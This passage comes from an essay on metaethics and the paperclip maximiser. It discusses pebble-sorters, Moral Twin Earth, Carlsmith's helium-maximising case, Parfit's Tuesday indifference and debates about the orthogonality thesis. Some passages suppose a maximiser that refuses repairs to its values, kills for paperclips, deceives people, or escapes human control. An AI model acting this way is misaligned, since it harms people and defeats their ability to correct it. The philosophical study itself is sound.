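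Each step of the researcher's case matches one that Yudkowsky makes for humans, and on his own theory of meaning the researcher says nothing false. In the pebble-sorters' language, "right" means p-right, and humans are not trying to be p-right. The prefixes make it possible to set out both sets of judgements in one language:

| Act | By the human standard | By the pebble-sorters' standard |
|---|---|---|
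| Scattering a heap of 13 to spare someone pain | h-right | p-wrong |
| Hurting someone to protect a heap of 13 | h-wrong | p-right |
| Scattering a heap of 91 that nobody else cares about | h-indifferent | p-right |

A human and a pebble-sorter could agree on every entry in the table, but each would act on a different column, and the table doesn't determine which column to act on. The human can say that people should act on the human column, but "should" already refers to that column.

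In Yudkowsky's account, each side's "should" refers to that side's own values. This gives each side an asymmetry in its own favour, but not a principled one. The account does correct the common mistake of thinking that "torture is wrong" is less true because pebble-sorters don't care about torture, or that it needs to be weakened to "torture is wrong for humans".

One reader tried to find a difference that both sides would have to recognise. He argued that well-being and cooperation make agents better at producing more of both, whereas a prime heap doesn't help anyone build another. Another reader replied that a sophisticated paperclip maximiser would also approve of cooperation, as a way to get more paperclips. The first reader's test has a further problem, because a paperclip factory that builds more factories would pass it. Even if only human values passed, we would still need a reason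 to give self-reinforcing values more weight.

### Whether the shared word is a coincidence

Another commenter added a pebble-sorting sage who taught that all heaps crumble and that the wise build none. The other pebble-sorters killed him. Someone, apparently Yudkowsky, replied that they "Pebblesorter::should have". The double colon comes from C++, a programming language in which programmers can use the same name in separate "namespaces". He explained that a name in one namespace has nothing to do with the same name in another, so on this reading the pebble-sorters' "should" shares only its spelling with ours.

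A reader objected, with good reason, that if the two functions were unrelated, nobody would have thought to give them the same name. The pebble-sorters use their word to decide what to do, criticise each other and condemn their ancestors. They fight wars over it and regret their mistakes. People who translate it as "should" are responding to that role, even though the word applies to quite different things.

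The paperclip maximiser is a harder case, because Yudkowsky's version has no notion of "should". It might never make the researcher's speech except to influence someone. This is a structural difference from the human, but it isn't clear that the difference justifies anything, since a human who acted out of kindness, without any thought of duty, would not seem less justified.

### Moral Twin Earth

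Philosophers had been arguing about a similar case since the early 1990s. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons called it Moral Twin Earth, after a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam. Putnam had imagined a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. He argued that the inhabitants' word "water" refers to XYZ, because that is what they have always used it for. If a visitor from Earth points at a river and says "That isn't water", and a local says "Yes, it is", they are not really disagreeing.

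Some moral realists had proposed to treat moral words in a similar way. In their view, "right" refers to whichever natural property guides people's use of the word, just as "water" refers to the substance in the rivers. Horgan and Timmons tested the proposal in three steps:

1. Suppose that on Earth the property is one that a consequentialist theory describes, so that people's use of "right" ultimately follows the results of actions.
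2. On Moral Twin Earth, people feel guilt more readily and sympathy less readily. Their use of "right" follows a property that a theory of duties describes. In other respects they use the word as Earth's people do, to decide how to act and to judge each other.
3. If the realists' proposal is correct, "right" means different things on the two planets. A visitor who says that it is right to break a promise to prevent a greater harm, and a local who says that it isn't, are not disagreeing.

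Horgan and Timmons thought the last result was plainly wrong. The visitor and the local seem to mean the same thing by "right" but disagree about what is right. If so, the property that guides people's use of a moral word doesn't determine what the word means.

Yudkowsky's theory of meaning differs in detail from the one Horgan and Timmons attacked, but it has the same implication for two species with different standards. Their case therefore counts against his theory too, at least for people who share the intuition. The pebble-sorters make the intuition easy to miss because their concerns are so remote from human ones. But if the inhabitants of Moral Twin Earth had their values changed a little at a time until they cared only about primes, there would be no obvious point at which they stopped disagreeing with humans and began to talk about something else. Yudkowsky could reply that disagreement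 fades gradually as two standards share less, but that would blur the line between a mistaken human and an alien that isn't mistaken.

Other philosophers have questioned how much the intuition proves. Janice Dowell argues that people's reactions to a language that nobody speaks are poor evidence about what its words mean. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argue that people can disagree even when they mean different things by a word. Sports fans arguing about whether a racehorse is an athlete may use "athlete" differently and still have a real dispute about how to use it. A human and a pebble-sorter could disagree in this way about what to call "right", though neither would have much reason to give in.

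If the intuition is sound, the two sides in the mirror problem share at least one question. A realist could then say that one side has answered it incorrectly, and a principled asymmetry would be possible. But we can't tell from the case which side that would be. Horgan and Timmons themselves don't think that moral judgements describe properties. On a view like theirs, the visitor and the local are committed to incompatible ways of acting, and the two commitments can still mirror each other.

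### Alternative normative concepts

In *Normative thought and the boundaries of language*, a short 2017 essay for Oxford University Press's blog, Matti Eklund imagines a community called the Tragic. They care deeply about doing what they call "right", even against their own interests, and they are very good at working out what that is. They may be better than we are in both respects. But their word "right" applies to different actions than ours does, and these might include brutally sacrificing a small child for some supposed greater goal.

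We and the Tragic would pity each other for using the wrong concepts. Going by the story so far, Eklund writes, "the situation is symmetrical". The Tragic are as conscientious and reflective as humans, so neither quality favours one side's concepts over the other's.

He then raises a problem that Yudkowsky's answer doesn't address. In ordinary moral thinking, we try to establish which actions are right. If other concepts could guide action equally well, there seems to be a further question about which concepts are the proper ones to use. But "proper" is itself one of our concepts. If we ask whether we ought to keep using "ought", and answer yes, we are like a corrupt government that certifies its own legitimacy. Asking the question in the Tragic's language would have the same defect, but in favour of the Tragic's concepts.

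Eklund describes three reactions. Some people will say there is no further question, only facts about what is right and about what falls under other possible concepts. This is close to Yudkowsky's position. Others will look for a way to state the question after all. Still others will say the question is real but nobody can express it, as Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested when he spoke of ethics as running against the boundaries of language.

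The first reaction is attractive because a question that nobody can state may not be a real question. But it implies that the mirror problem has no principled asymmetry, since if there are only h-facts and p-facts, nothing beyond the two standards could favour either. A person who accepts this can still oppose the pebble-sorters as fiercely as before.

In *Choosing Normative Concepts*, published the same year, Eklund discusses a possible solution for the "ardent realist", who thinks that reality itself favours some ways of acting. Perhaps a word's role fixes what it refers to. Any word that people use to settle what to do would then refer to the same property, whatever they applied it to. The Tragic's "right" would mean what ours does, and at least one community would be badly mistaken about what is right. The same would be true of the pebble-sorters if they use "correct" to settle what to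 do.

This is the reverse of Yudkowsky's view that a word refers to the standard behind it. The reversed view would mean the two sides were talking about the same thing, but it needs an explanation of how a word's role could pick out one property rather than another. It is fairly clear how using a word to settle what to do can influence people's behaviour, but much less clear how the word could refer to something that neither community has ever managed to track.

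### Dasgupta's parity argument

Shamik Dasgupta argues that ethical concepts are on a par, so people have to choose which to use. He has developed part of the case in work on non-naturalism, the view that there are moral properties outside the natural world that science describes. Even if goodness is such a property, it doesn't follow that anyone has a reason to promote it. Someone would still have to explain why this property has authority over what people do, and calling it non-natural doesn't explain that. A pebble-sorter could claim with equal confidence that correctness is a non-natural property of heaps.

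Dasgupta has made a related argument about concepts for describing the world. It uses the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", which applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things not examined before then. Most people think "green" is a better concept than "grue". Some metaphysicians say this is because "green" matches the real structure of the world more closely. Dasgupta asks why it is better to use concepts that match this structure. Unless there is an answer, he argues, "structure" is only a flattering name for the distinctions people already draw.

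This makes the mirror problem harder for a realist to solve in the human's favour. The realist needs a fact that both singles out one concept and gives agents a reason to use it. If we discovered only that "right" refers to some special property and "p-right" doesn't, the pebble-sorter could accept the discovery and still ask why it should care about special properties.

People who must choose between concepts that are on a par can only choose with the values they have, so parity doesn't imply that they should toss a coin. A human will choose human concepts for human reasons, such as the suffering that the alternatives would permit, and the pebble-sorter will choose its own for the sake of the heaps, so each will keep the concepts it started with.

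"On a par" is also ambiguous. It may mean that ethical concepts are equally good, but that is itself a value judgement, and most humans would reject it for a concept that permits sacrificing a child. Or it may mean that nothing independent of all such concepts ranks one above another. This second reading fits Dasgupta's argument better, and someone can accept it and still think the pebble-sorters' values are terrible. A determined realist will still deny it and say that one concept matches an authoritative fact about what to do. But even if the realist is right, that concept may not be the human one, and could be one that neither humans nor pebble-sorters have ever used.

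## If the right thing to do were to make helium

In *Alienation and meta-ethics*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2020) describes a world where the realist is right and humans have the wrong values. In that world, everyone should make as much helium as possible. Philosophers eventually discover this, and people understand and accept it, but they can't bring themselves to want helium.

Carlsmith imagines aliens who care about helium and are aghast that humans spend their time on games and love while missing chances to make helium. The aliens think humans are indifferent to what matters, which is the complaint humans usually make about the paperclip maximiser.

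The case raises the question of whether people can be completely alienated from what they should do, meaning that it would not appeal to them at all even if they fully understood the world and the consequences of their actions. Carlsmith uses "should" to mean the verdict people reach after weighing everything, including non-moral considerations. "Should" in this sense applies to whether to eat a cupcake as well as whether to make helium.

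### Understanding without caring

Carlsmith compares the human predicament to akrasia, or failing to do what one knows one should do, but across the whole species. He thinks sociopathy may be a better comparison, since people in his story know they are doing wrong and feel nothing about it.

Some of them might make helium anyway, out of duty. They might look for something to like about it, raise their children to like it or rewire their own brains. In Carlsmith's story they already understand everything there is to understand, so they wouldn't be taking the value of helium on trust, and further teaching wouldn't help.

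He admits this is hard to imagine, because it isn't clear what could prove that helium is the highest good without also showing people something attractive about it. He suspects the set-up may be confused, because it assumes that someone can fully understand why they should do a thing and still not be moved at all. Some realists would reply that there may be no "why", and that the value of helium could just be a brute fact.

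Anyone who finds the human case incoherent should also doubt that a maximiser could fully understand why people matter and still go on making paperclips. Bostrom's version avoids this difficulty because he allowed that a very capable agent might lack the faculty needed to grasp such facts fully.

### Three views of what the maximiser should do

Carlsmith distinguishes three views by asking whether what an agent should do depends on its current values, and whether ideal understanding would always align its values with what it should do.

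Externalist realists answer no to both questions. They think the truth about what to do is independent of anyone's concerns, and that an agent can know it without caring about it. Carlsmith compares such truths to baseball statistics, since someone can know which minor-league player has the best batting average and not care about it. On this view, if the truth is that everyone should promote flourishing, then the maximiser should too, and after ideal reflection it would know this and still want paperclips.

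Internalist realists agree that the truth is independent of anyone's concerns, but they think nobody can fully understand it without coming to care about it. On this view, humans who saw what the aliens see in helium would want to make it. They could recall its appeal later, when choosing between making more helium and rescuing an old dog from a ditch. A maximiser that understood everything would likewise lose its interest in paperclips. Carlsmith pictures a meeting of mature civilisations that began with many different aims and all ended up with helium machines.

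Internalist realism is the kind of realism that most attracts Carlsmith, but he can't see how it would work. Facts usually motivate people only by connecting with something they already want, as when a train's departure time matters to someone who wants to catch it. Internalist realists need facts that can change an agent's motivation whatever it wanted before, and Carlsmith thinks they should admit they don't have even a rudimentary account of how this happens. He also thinks the view is in tension with the orthogonality thesis, which he considers probably correct.

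Wei Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, a post on LessWrong, includes a milder version of internalist realism, in which most species that build intergalactic civilisations discover what they should want. Paperclip maximisers still arise occasionally, but they remain a minor presence or more sophisticated minds take them over. The universe would then have few paperclip factories even if understanding never changed any maximiser's mind. In a reply to the post, the commenter, apparently Yudkowsky, rejects internalism altogether, arguing that people who believe some facts would motivate every possible mind are mistaking their own reaction to a fact for a property of the fact.

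Internalist anti-realists think that what an agent should do depends on what it cares about. The versions Carlsmith takes most seriously appeal to idealised values, meaning what the agent would care about if it were fully informed and had reflected carefully. On this view, an agent can't fully understand what it should do without being motivated to do it, because it should pursue whatever it would care about after such reflection. An ideally coherent maximiser would still want paperclips, so it should make them, even if that means killing someone.

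| View | What the maximiser should do | What it would want on ideal reflection | Carlsmith's problem with the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Externalist realism | Promote flourishing, or whatever the truth requires | Paperclips | Breaks the intuitive link between understanding and motivation |
| Internalist realism | Promote flourishing, or whatever the truth requires | Flourishing, or whatever the truth requires | Hard to explain how the facts could change an agent's values |
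| Internalist anti-realism | Make paperclips | Paperclips | Implies that the maximiser should make paperclips |

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Alienation and meta-ethics* pointed out that it had left out one of the four possible combinations of answers to its two yes-or-no questions. What an agent should do might depend on its values, yet fail to motivate it even when it understood everything. The commenter compared the agent to a mathematician, who chooses which objects to study but not what is true of them. In the same way, an agent's concerns might pick out a moral standard that turns out to require something the agent finds repellent. So an anti-realist isn't automatically safe from alienation. Carlsmith's version avoids it by defining what the agent should do as what it would want on reflection.

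### What this means for the human and the maximiser

Either form of realism allows a principled asymmetry between the two agents, but neither establishes which agent the asymmetry favours. If it were true that everyone should make paperclips, the maximiser would be right and humans would be wrong.

If the right thing to do were to make helium, both agents would have the wrong values. Suppose that, in the lever example, reducing everything to rubble also releases a large underground store of helium, and that neither the town nor the warehouse produces any. Both agents gave rubble a utility of 0. The best available lever is now the one that produces the warehouse with a probability of 10 per cent and rubble otherwise. The human pulls the town lever and produces no helium. The maximiser pulls the best lever, but only because it hopes for the warehouse, so it does the right thing by accident.

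On externalist realism, even if human values were correct, evolution could have given people the right concerns by luck, just as a programming error could have given the maximiser the wrong ones. There would still be a principled asymmetry, since the truth would justify favouring human values. But it wouldn't follow that humans had been any better than the maximiser at finding out what matters.

Internalist realism also protects present human concerns less than it might seem to. It rules out a world in which people understand the value of helium and remain indifferent, but not one in which they understand it and give up their friends, music and children to make more. They would be happy with the change, but someone who loves those things now may not find that reassuring.

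Internalist anti-realism rules out the possibility that people ought to make helium, as long as they would not come to care about helium on ideal reflection. By the same reasoning, the maximiser is not mistaken to make paperclips if it would still care about them on ideal reflection. Carlsmith accepts that people could still fight it, trade with it or restrain it, but he thinks they would lose the hope of showing that it is mistaken about its basic reasons for action. An anti-realist who wants to keep that hope needs some standard beyond each agent's idealised values, and by that standard, making helium might be right.

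The protection has a further limit. In a later essay on how anti-realists should think about ethics, Carlsmith worries that if nothing outside a person's reflection constrains it, it could lead them anywhere, even to maximising bricks, and would thereby make that the right thing to do. They wouldn't be alienated from bricks at the end, though they might be horrified now to learn where they were heading.

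Some realists argue that people should act as if realism were true even if it probably isn't, because almost nothing would matter if it were false. Carlsmith rejects this argument. Someone who accepted it would still need to know whether to build towns or make helium.

### Whether helium is a real possibility

Richard Chappell, who objected to Yudkowsky's account of moral disagreement, defends a form of externalist realism. In *Ruling out Helium-Maximizing* (2021), he replies that realists needn't worry about helium. In his view, the basic truths about what matters are like truths of arithmetic: they could not have been different, and people who know them do so by thinking rather than by observation. A pebble-sorter who said that 91 "might be prime" would be describing its own ignorance, because 91 is not prime in any possible world. Chappell thinks that people are not ignorant about helium,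 and that they can already know that pain is bad and that helium is not the ultimate good.

Chappell compares two reasons for rejecting helium. An internalist can say that it can't be what people should pursue, because it would never appeal to them even on ideal reflection. An externalist can say that well-being matters and helium doesn't. He prefers the externalist's reason because it concerns what is wrong with the proposal, while the internalist's concerns only the psychology of the person rejecting it. The internalist's reason also fails against someone who would want only helium after ideal reflection. Chappell wants to be able to say that this person is mistaken, and externalism allows him to.

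Externalism also allows for smaller errors. Chappell mentions prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. He is nearly certain that he wouldn't accept it even after ideal reflection, but he thinks it might still be true. If it is, he would still be slightly wrong about what matters after ideal reflection, which an internalist has to regard as impossible.

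If Chappell is right, there is a principled asymmetry between humans and the maximiser, and it favours humans. But his argument requires that people know that well-being matters, not just that they care about it. A helium-lover could claim with equal confidence to know that helium matters. Chappell can reply that only one of them has knowledge, as in the dispute over the shape of the Earth. But that dispute has evidence that doesn't depend on either side's convictions, such as ships sinking below the horizon. In *Alienation and meta-ethics*, Carlsmith says that philosophers currently rely on intuitions closely tied to what humans care about, so they would be unlikely to discover that helium matters, even if it does.

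Chappell concedes that how people can have such knowledge is an interesting question, and he defends an answer elsewhere. In an essay on C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, Carlsmith calls the difficulty of explaining moral knowledge the strongest objection to moral realism. He adds that mathematics and consciousness raise similar difficulties, which nobody has satisfactorily explained either, and he suspects that he dismisses realism less confidently than the typical LessWrong reader. So Chappell's defence is reasonable for someone who already thinks that people have moral knowledge. Someone trying to judge impartially between the human and the maximiser couldn't use it, because they are still trying to assess whether well-being matters.

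### Treating one's own motivation as broken

Carlsmith says that the division between realism and anti-realism matters less in his own life than the division between externalist realism and the two internalist views. He illustrates this with a person who wakes up after death in a cage in Hell. Demon guards say that God wants the prisoner to stay there, perhaps for ever, without resisting. The prisoner can't see how this is just. On either internalist view, the prisoner can at least be confident that the right choice, whether to endure the punishment or try to escape, is one they would endorse wholeheartedly if they understood the situation. On externalist realism, enduring the punishment may be right even if the prisoner could never see why.

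The philosopher Jack Samuel argues that a theory of what people should do can alienate them from each other as well as from their own reasons. Carlsmith's prisoner is alienated in the second way.

One commenter on the essay, an externalist realist and a practising Christian, thought that if there is most reason to promote helium, someone who doesn't care about it should regard their own motivation as broken. The commenter didn't blame the person for this fault but thought they should try to correct it, and hoped that the prisoner in Hell could take some comfort from thinking the same way.

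Carlsmith agreed that this is a sensible answer for an externalist realist. He still found it strange that a person who understands everything about reality could be cut off from seeing what is good about helium. He acknowledged that the case is odd and that the notions of being "cut off" and of "understanding" are tricky.

The commenter's advice at least applies equally to both agents. If promoting flourishing is right, the maximiser's motivation is broken, and it should repair itself for the same reason that humans should if making helium is right. But the advice can only move an agent that wants to do what is right. A person who doesn't care about helium might still have this wish, and it could lead them to change their other wishes. The maximiser lacks it, so it would refuse the repair, just as it refused the pill that would make it care about people. This structural difference could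 leave humans worse off by their present values, because if making helium is right, the conscientious human gives up everything they love while the maximiser carries on as before.

Many people would doubt that the conscientious human is admirable. Philosophers sometimes call a person a "moral fetishist" if they care about doing right as such and not about what makes actions right. In ordinary life a person can care about both, but nobody in the helium case cares about helium, so the only possible motive is the bare wish to do right. Clarke-Doane (2026) brings up the moral fetishist in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, while discussing Timothy Williamson's recent defence of externalist realism. Clarke-Doane suggests that people may not need to know what they ought to do in order to settle what to do, and asks who would then care whether realism is true. A human who has just learned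 that making helium is right could reasonably ask the same question.

The word "broken" is also a problem. A heart that doesn't pump is broken because hearts are for pumping. If God made people to pursue what is right, then people who can't care about it are not working as intended, and the commenter's description fits. Without a designer, it is less clear that human motivation is for tracking what is right, and evolution didn't select people for an interest in helium. "Broken" may then mean only that people don't want what they should want, which was already part of the description of the case.

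### Whether the maximiser "should" make paperclips

Another commenter thought that Carlsmith's considerations counted against moral realism, and that Carlsmith had made anti-realism look weaker than it is. When this commenter says that someone should do something, he means roughly that following the moral theory he endorses would require them to do it. By a moral theory he means a subset of his own preferences, such as those about how to treat others that don't depend on the details of his life and that he could apply to everyone. No theory he endorses supports turning people into paperclips, so he wouldn't say that the maximiser should do it.

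If the maximiser said "I should make paperclips", he still wouldn't have to agree that this was true from its point of view. The maximiser doesn't endorse a moral theory, and endorsing something can't be true or false anyway. He would expand "X should do Y" into "X should do Y according to Z; hooray for Z".

This is related to a view that A. J. Ayer defended in 1936. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* explains that Ayer thought a person who says "Stealing money is wrong" isn't stating anything true or false. It is as if they had said "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. The commenter keeps a factual part, which is what the theory recommends, and adds the cheer. The commenter argued that this fits the way people talk, because agreeing that the maximiser was right to say it should make paperclips feels very different from agreeing that it wants to make them.

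Carlsmith asked whether, on this account, "I should create flourishing" would be true when the commenter said it. The commenter answered that it wouldn't be true or false as a whole, because part of it is a cheer. This answer is consistent, but it makes the human's claim no truer than the maximiser's, since the maximiser could cheer for paperclips in the same way. The commenter has found a good reason not to say that the maximiser should make paperclips, and so avoids the problem in the last row of the table. But he hasn't shown that the maximiser is mistaken about anything, which is the hope Carlsmith regretted losing. Yudkowsky's account of "right" has the same limitation, although on his account the human's claim is true.

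Carlsmith also doubted that it matters whether the maximiser has a moral theory. It is easy to imagine one that believes every agent should make as many paperclips as possible, and accepts that others should melt it down if its metal would make more. This principle would apply to everyone and wouldn't depend on the details of the maximiser's own life.

The commenter granted that this was not central to his argument, but he thought such a maximiser would seem less alien. People might be able to reason with it by asking whether it would want to be in pain. He suggested, as an optimistic possibility, that any rational agent strongly committed to universal principles would end up with a reasonable morality. Asking about pain is unlikely to bring a maximiser to such a morality by itself. A maximiser that feels no pain could ignore the question, and one that does could say it would gladly suffer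 for more paperclips. His suggestion would need an argument that some aims are irrational however consistently an agent holds them.

The commenter's definition also covers less than Carlsmith's question, which was what an agent should do all things considered. That includes whether to have a cupcake, and few people consult a moral theory about that. A maximiser with no moral theory still has to choose a lever. Everyone can agree that, in the original example, the warehouse lever is better for getting paperclips. A human can accept this and still decline to say that the maximiser should pull it, because "should" would sound like approval. For the same reason, the maximiser, if it used the word at all, could decline to say that the human should choose the town.

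## Consistent people with strange aims

Some philosophers think an aim can be irrational even if the person who holds it is consistent and has every fact right. Their examples are about people, which is useful here because an objection to the paperclip maximiser might be only a reaction to machines. If a person with an equally pointless aim seems mistaken in the same way, the objection is to the aim.

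### The man who ignores Tuesdays

The best-known example comes from *Reasons and Persons*, by Derek Parfit (1984). In it, a man cares about his future pleasures and pains much as other people do, except that he never cares about any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday pain will hurt and that he will feel it himself. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

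Followers of Hume hold that we can call a desire irrational only if it involves a mistake in the person's beliefs or reasoning. Parfit disagrees. He thinks it is irrational to treat equally bad pains differently just because of where or when they occur, if the line between them is arbitrary. One of his examples is a man who cares half as much about anything more than a year away, so he would choose three weeks of pain in 13 months over two weeks of pain in 11 months. Another is a man who gives generously to flood victims within a mile of his home but won't help those a mile and a quarter away.

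Parfit adds that someone with no concern for others at all is deplorable but may not be irrational. This makes his test hard to use against the maximiser, which doesn't treat some pains as worse than others because it doesn't care about any of them. It also values every paperclip equally, whether it is made on a Tuesday or a Wednesday, nearby or in another galaxy. Many humans are less even-handed, since they care less about a pain the further off it is.

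Parfit's test doesn't cover caring about paperclips and not staples, because the two differ in themselves, not just in where or when they exist. A critic could still call that preference arbitrary, but they would need a wider test that specifies which differences between things matter, and the human and the maximiser would disagree about that as well.

### A coherent Caligula

The philosopher Allan Gibbard offered a nastier example, an "ideally coherent Caligula", named after the Roman emperor notorious for his cruelty. This Caligula wants other people to suffer as an end in itself, and he makes no error of fact or logic.

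People tend to find the maximiser baffling and this Caligula horrifying. Since he is human, the sense that something is wrong with a strange aim can't be only a prejudice against machines. But horror at his aim isn't evidence that he has overlooked anything. He also passes Parfit's test, as long as he welcomes everyone else's suffering equally, whatever the day. He does exempt himself, but most people also give their own pain special treatment.

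### Parfit's agony argument

In his later book *On What Matters*, Parfit used agony to attack subjectivism, the view that a person's reasons depend on what they want, or would want after informed deliberation. Sobel, in *Parfit’s Case against Subjectivism*, sets out the argument:

1. Everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony.
2. Someone might have no desire to avoid it, even after informed deliberation, and subjectivism would then imply that they have no such reason.
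3. Subjectivism is therefore false.

The man who ignores Tuesdays is the sort of person the second step requires. Parfit chose agony as his example because many subjectivists will say that a cruel person may have no reason to be kind, but would find it much harder to say that someone has no reason to avoid their own agony.

Parfit uses "agony" to mean the state of having a sensation that one intensely dislikes, not a sensation that is bad in itself. He thinks people have no reasons for disliking the sensation, but once they dislike it, they have a reason to avoid it.

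Sobel accepts the first step and rejects the second. He suggests that disliking a sensation may be a kind of desire, and an unusually well-informed one, since the person is having the sensation at the time. He also thinks that Parfit defines subjectivism too narrowly. A broader version could count what the man will dislike on Tuesday as well as what he wants on Monday, and so could imply that he has reason to avoid the operation he will hate.

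This seems to explain what is wrong with the man without appealing to reasons that are independent of what anyone wants. But the explanation doesn't apply to the maximiser. The man's later self will object to his choice, whereas no later version of the maximiser will wish it had made fewer paperclips. The explanation doesn't apply to Caligula either, because the people who object to his choices are his victims, not his later selves.

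The maximiser would have to be overlooking the fact that other people's agony counts against causing it. Its own agony isn't at issue, since Yudkowsky's version feels no pain, and it may know all about the agony of others, down to the number of people who would scream. Parfit (2001) says that facts give us reasons when they count in favour of a belief, a desire or an action, and that nobody can explain "counts in favour" in other terms. He mentions a reason not to jump that couldn't motivate him because he didn't know of it. The maximiser, by contrast, would know the fact but miss its significance. We could explain what it had missed only by repeating that suffering matters.

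This needn't be a problem for a realist, because Parfit thinks time and necessity are also impossible to explain in simpler terms. But Caligula, like the helium-lover, could claim the opposite just as confidently.

Even if the agony argument succeeds, it shows only that a reason exists. Parfit allowed that some agents may be unable to respond to the reasons they have. To conclude that the maximiser would stop, we must also assume that an agent who grasps a reason is moved to act on it. Externalist realists reject that assumption.

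### Street's defence of the eccentrics

Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) argues that consistent people with strange aims are not mistaken. Like the internalist anti-realists, she thinks that people's reasons depend on their own values, so a Caligula who values torture has reason to torture. She argues that such people seem irrational largely because the stories about them leave so much out.

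Richard Chappell describes and criticises Street's treatment of Parfit's man in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Street considers two ways of filling in the story. In the first, the man's preferences change at midnight, so he books the operation on Monday and tries to escape it on Tuesday. This is almost like two agents taking turns with one body, and it may trouble us because one is harming the other.

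In the second case, the man doesn't care about Tuesday pain even while he is having it. Street calls him Indy and supposes that evolution somehow gave him a regular cycle of detachment. On Tuesdays he is as calm about pain as a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. He doesn't suffer in the ordinary way, so booking the operation for a Tuesday looks sensible.

Chappell replies that Indy isn't the man Parfit had in mind. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it was Tuesday. He is avoiding suffering, as most people do, and his suffering happens to follow the calendar. To separate the two motives, Chappell offers him a choice:

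- intense suffering on Tuesday, after someone has convinced him that it is Wednesday, so that he minds it fully
- moderate suffering on Wednesday

If Indy chooses Wednesday, he was never really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable.

This is a good objection to using Indy as a stand-in for Parfit's man. But it doesn't show that the man overlooks a reason independent of everyone's attitudes. In Chappell's version he hates the pain when it comes, so a subjectivist who counts future dislikes can also say that he chose badly.

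Street's method works better on the maximiser, because the maximiser has no hidden suffering to bring out and no later self to consult. Adding detail about its factories and plans makes it seem more alien but doesn't reveal a mistake in its reasoning.

The real Caligula presumably wanted banquets, revenge and applause. An ideally coherent Caligula would give all of these up whenever that produced more suffering, and would retire into obscurity if a more efficient torturer could replace him. Described this fully, he is hard to recognise as a cruel man and looks more like a paperclip maximiser with suffering in place of paperclips. A realist can reply that he is still wrong about suffering, and that our judgements about such a remote character are unreliable whether we find him mistaken or not. That seems fair, but it also makes our first reaction to Caligula weaker evidence that he is mistaken.

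### Would a clever enough agent see that paperclips do not matter?

One realist blogger uses Parfit's man to challenge the orthogonality thesis. The blogger argues that if some things are objectively worth pursuing, a fully rational person would realise that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. By the same reasoning, an AI far more intelligent than any human would realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, so it would stop making them.

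The blogger puts the probability of moral realism at about 85 per cent and that of the orthogonality thesis near 50 per cent, so the claim is only that the thesis isn't obvious. Being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser doesn't show that one is likely. We can also imagine a genius who reasons superbly about everything except evolution, which he denies, yet nobody expects a superintelligence to deny evolution. The blogger also points out that a machine capable of taking over the world would have to know a lot of mathematics. If it can discover truths about numbers, which are not part of the natural world, it might also be able to discover moral truths.

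The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raises a related doubt about the claim that the maximiser could master human moral philosophy, to deceive people better, yet never use it to question its own goal. He accepts that this is possible but doesn't think it is trivial.

A commenter, apparently Chappell, disagreed with the blogger, though both are realists and think it irrational not to care about pain on future Tuesdays. He distinguished procedural rationality (roughly, intelligence), which includes weighing evidence and avoiding contradictions, from substantive rationality (roughly, wisdom), which is responding correctly to reasons. Parfit's man may have plenty of procedural rationality and still be crazy.

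The commenter compared the possible sets of beliefs to a giant spider's web with many centres, each perfectly coherent. Reasoning takes a thinker along the strands towards a centre, but nothing marks which one is true. An agent that starts out valuing paperclips may just become a more coherent paperclip maximiser. He also doubted the comparison with mathematics, because false beliefs about what is possible or necessary might turn out to be incoherent, while false moral beliefs don't seem to be.

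The blogger replied that reasoning also lets people grasp new truths. Someone who saw nothing wrong with ignoring Tuesdays might realise on reflection that it is a mistake. People do have experiences like this, but they would have the same experience if reflection had only revealed something they already cared about. The maximiser has no hidden concern for pleasure that reflection could reveal.

The blogger's last step, from realising that paperclips don't matter to giving them up, depends on the premise about motivation. A Humean would say that this realisation can't move an agent with no relevant desire. The blogger answers that a fully rational person would not ignore pain on future Tuesdays. But Parfit's man already knows all the facts about his pain and isn't moved by them. If "fully rational" means being moved by whatever reasons there are, the last step follows, but the blogger then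 has to show that great intelligence makes an agent fully rational in that sense. The existence of clever psychopaths suggests that it may not. The blogger suggests that psychopaths, like many humans, may fail to do what they have most reason to do, and that a fully rational AI wouldn't have this weakness. But this again assumes that a highly intelligent AI would be fully rational.

### Knowing what pain is like

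In an online exchange with Yudkowsky, the philosopher David Pearce suggested that the maximiser might be overlooking what pain feels like. He argued that anyone who isn't profoundly disturbed by torture hasn't understood it. He thought a machine that discovered agony and bliss for the first time would have learned something momentous, and he couldn't see how it would keep its goal.

Yudkowsky replied that the maximiser could predict everything a person in pain would do, including the papers they would write about feelings being impossible to describe, without having any feelings itself. If understanding a feeling required being moved by it, humans could never understand what it is like for a maximiser to feel drawn to paperclips without starting to make paperclips themselves.

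Another participant reasonably doubted that prediction is enough, since a machine could know that an injury causes a cry without knowing that it hurts. Someone else suggested that if the maximiser simulated suffering people in enough detail, the simulations might suffer too, and part of the maximiser would then know how pain feels. A further commenter accepted this but said it would change nothing unless that part controlled what the maximiser did. He added that the maximiser might even understand that causing suffering is wrong, without this changing how it acts.

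The same difficulty arises with a human like Caligula, who may know exactly how agony feels and want other people to suffer it for that reason. Pearce could reply that Caligula hasn't really understood agony. But if understanding agony requires being moved to prevent it, Pearce has built his premise about motivation into the definition of "understand".

### Two senses of intelligence

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon made a related objection in 2021. As they present it, the usual argument that AI threatens humanity has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They argue that the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. The first refers to general intelligence, which is at least human-level ability in every relevant field, while the second refers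 to instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goals one has.

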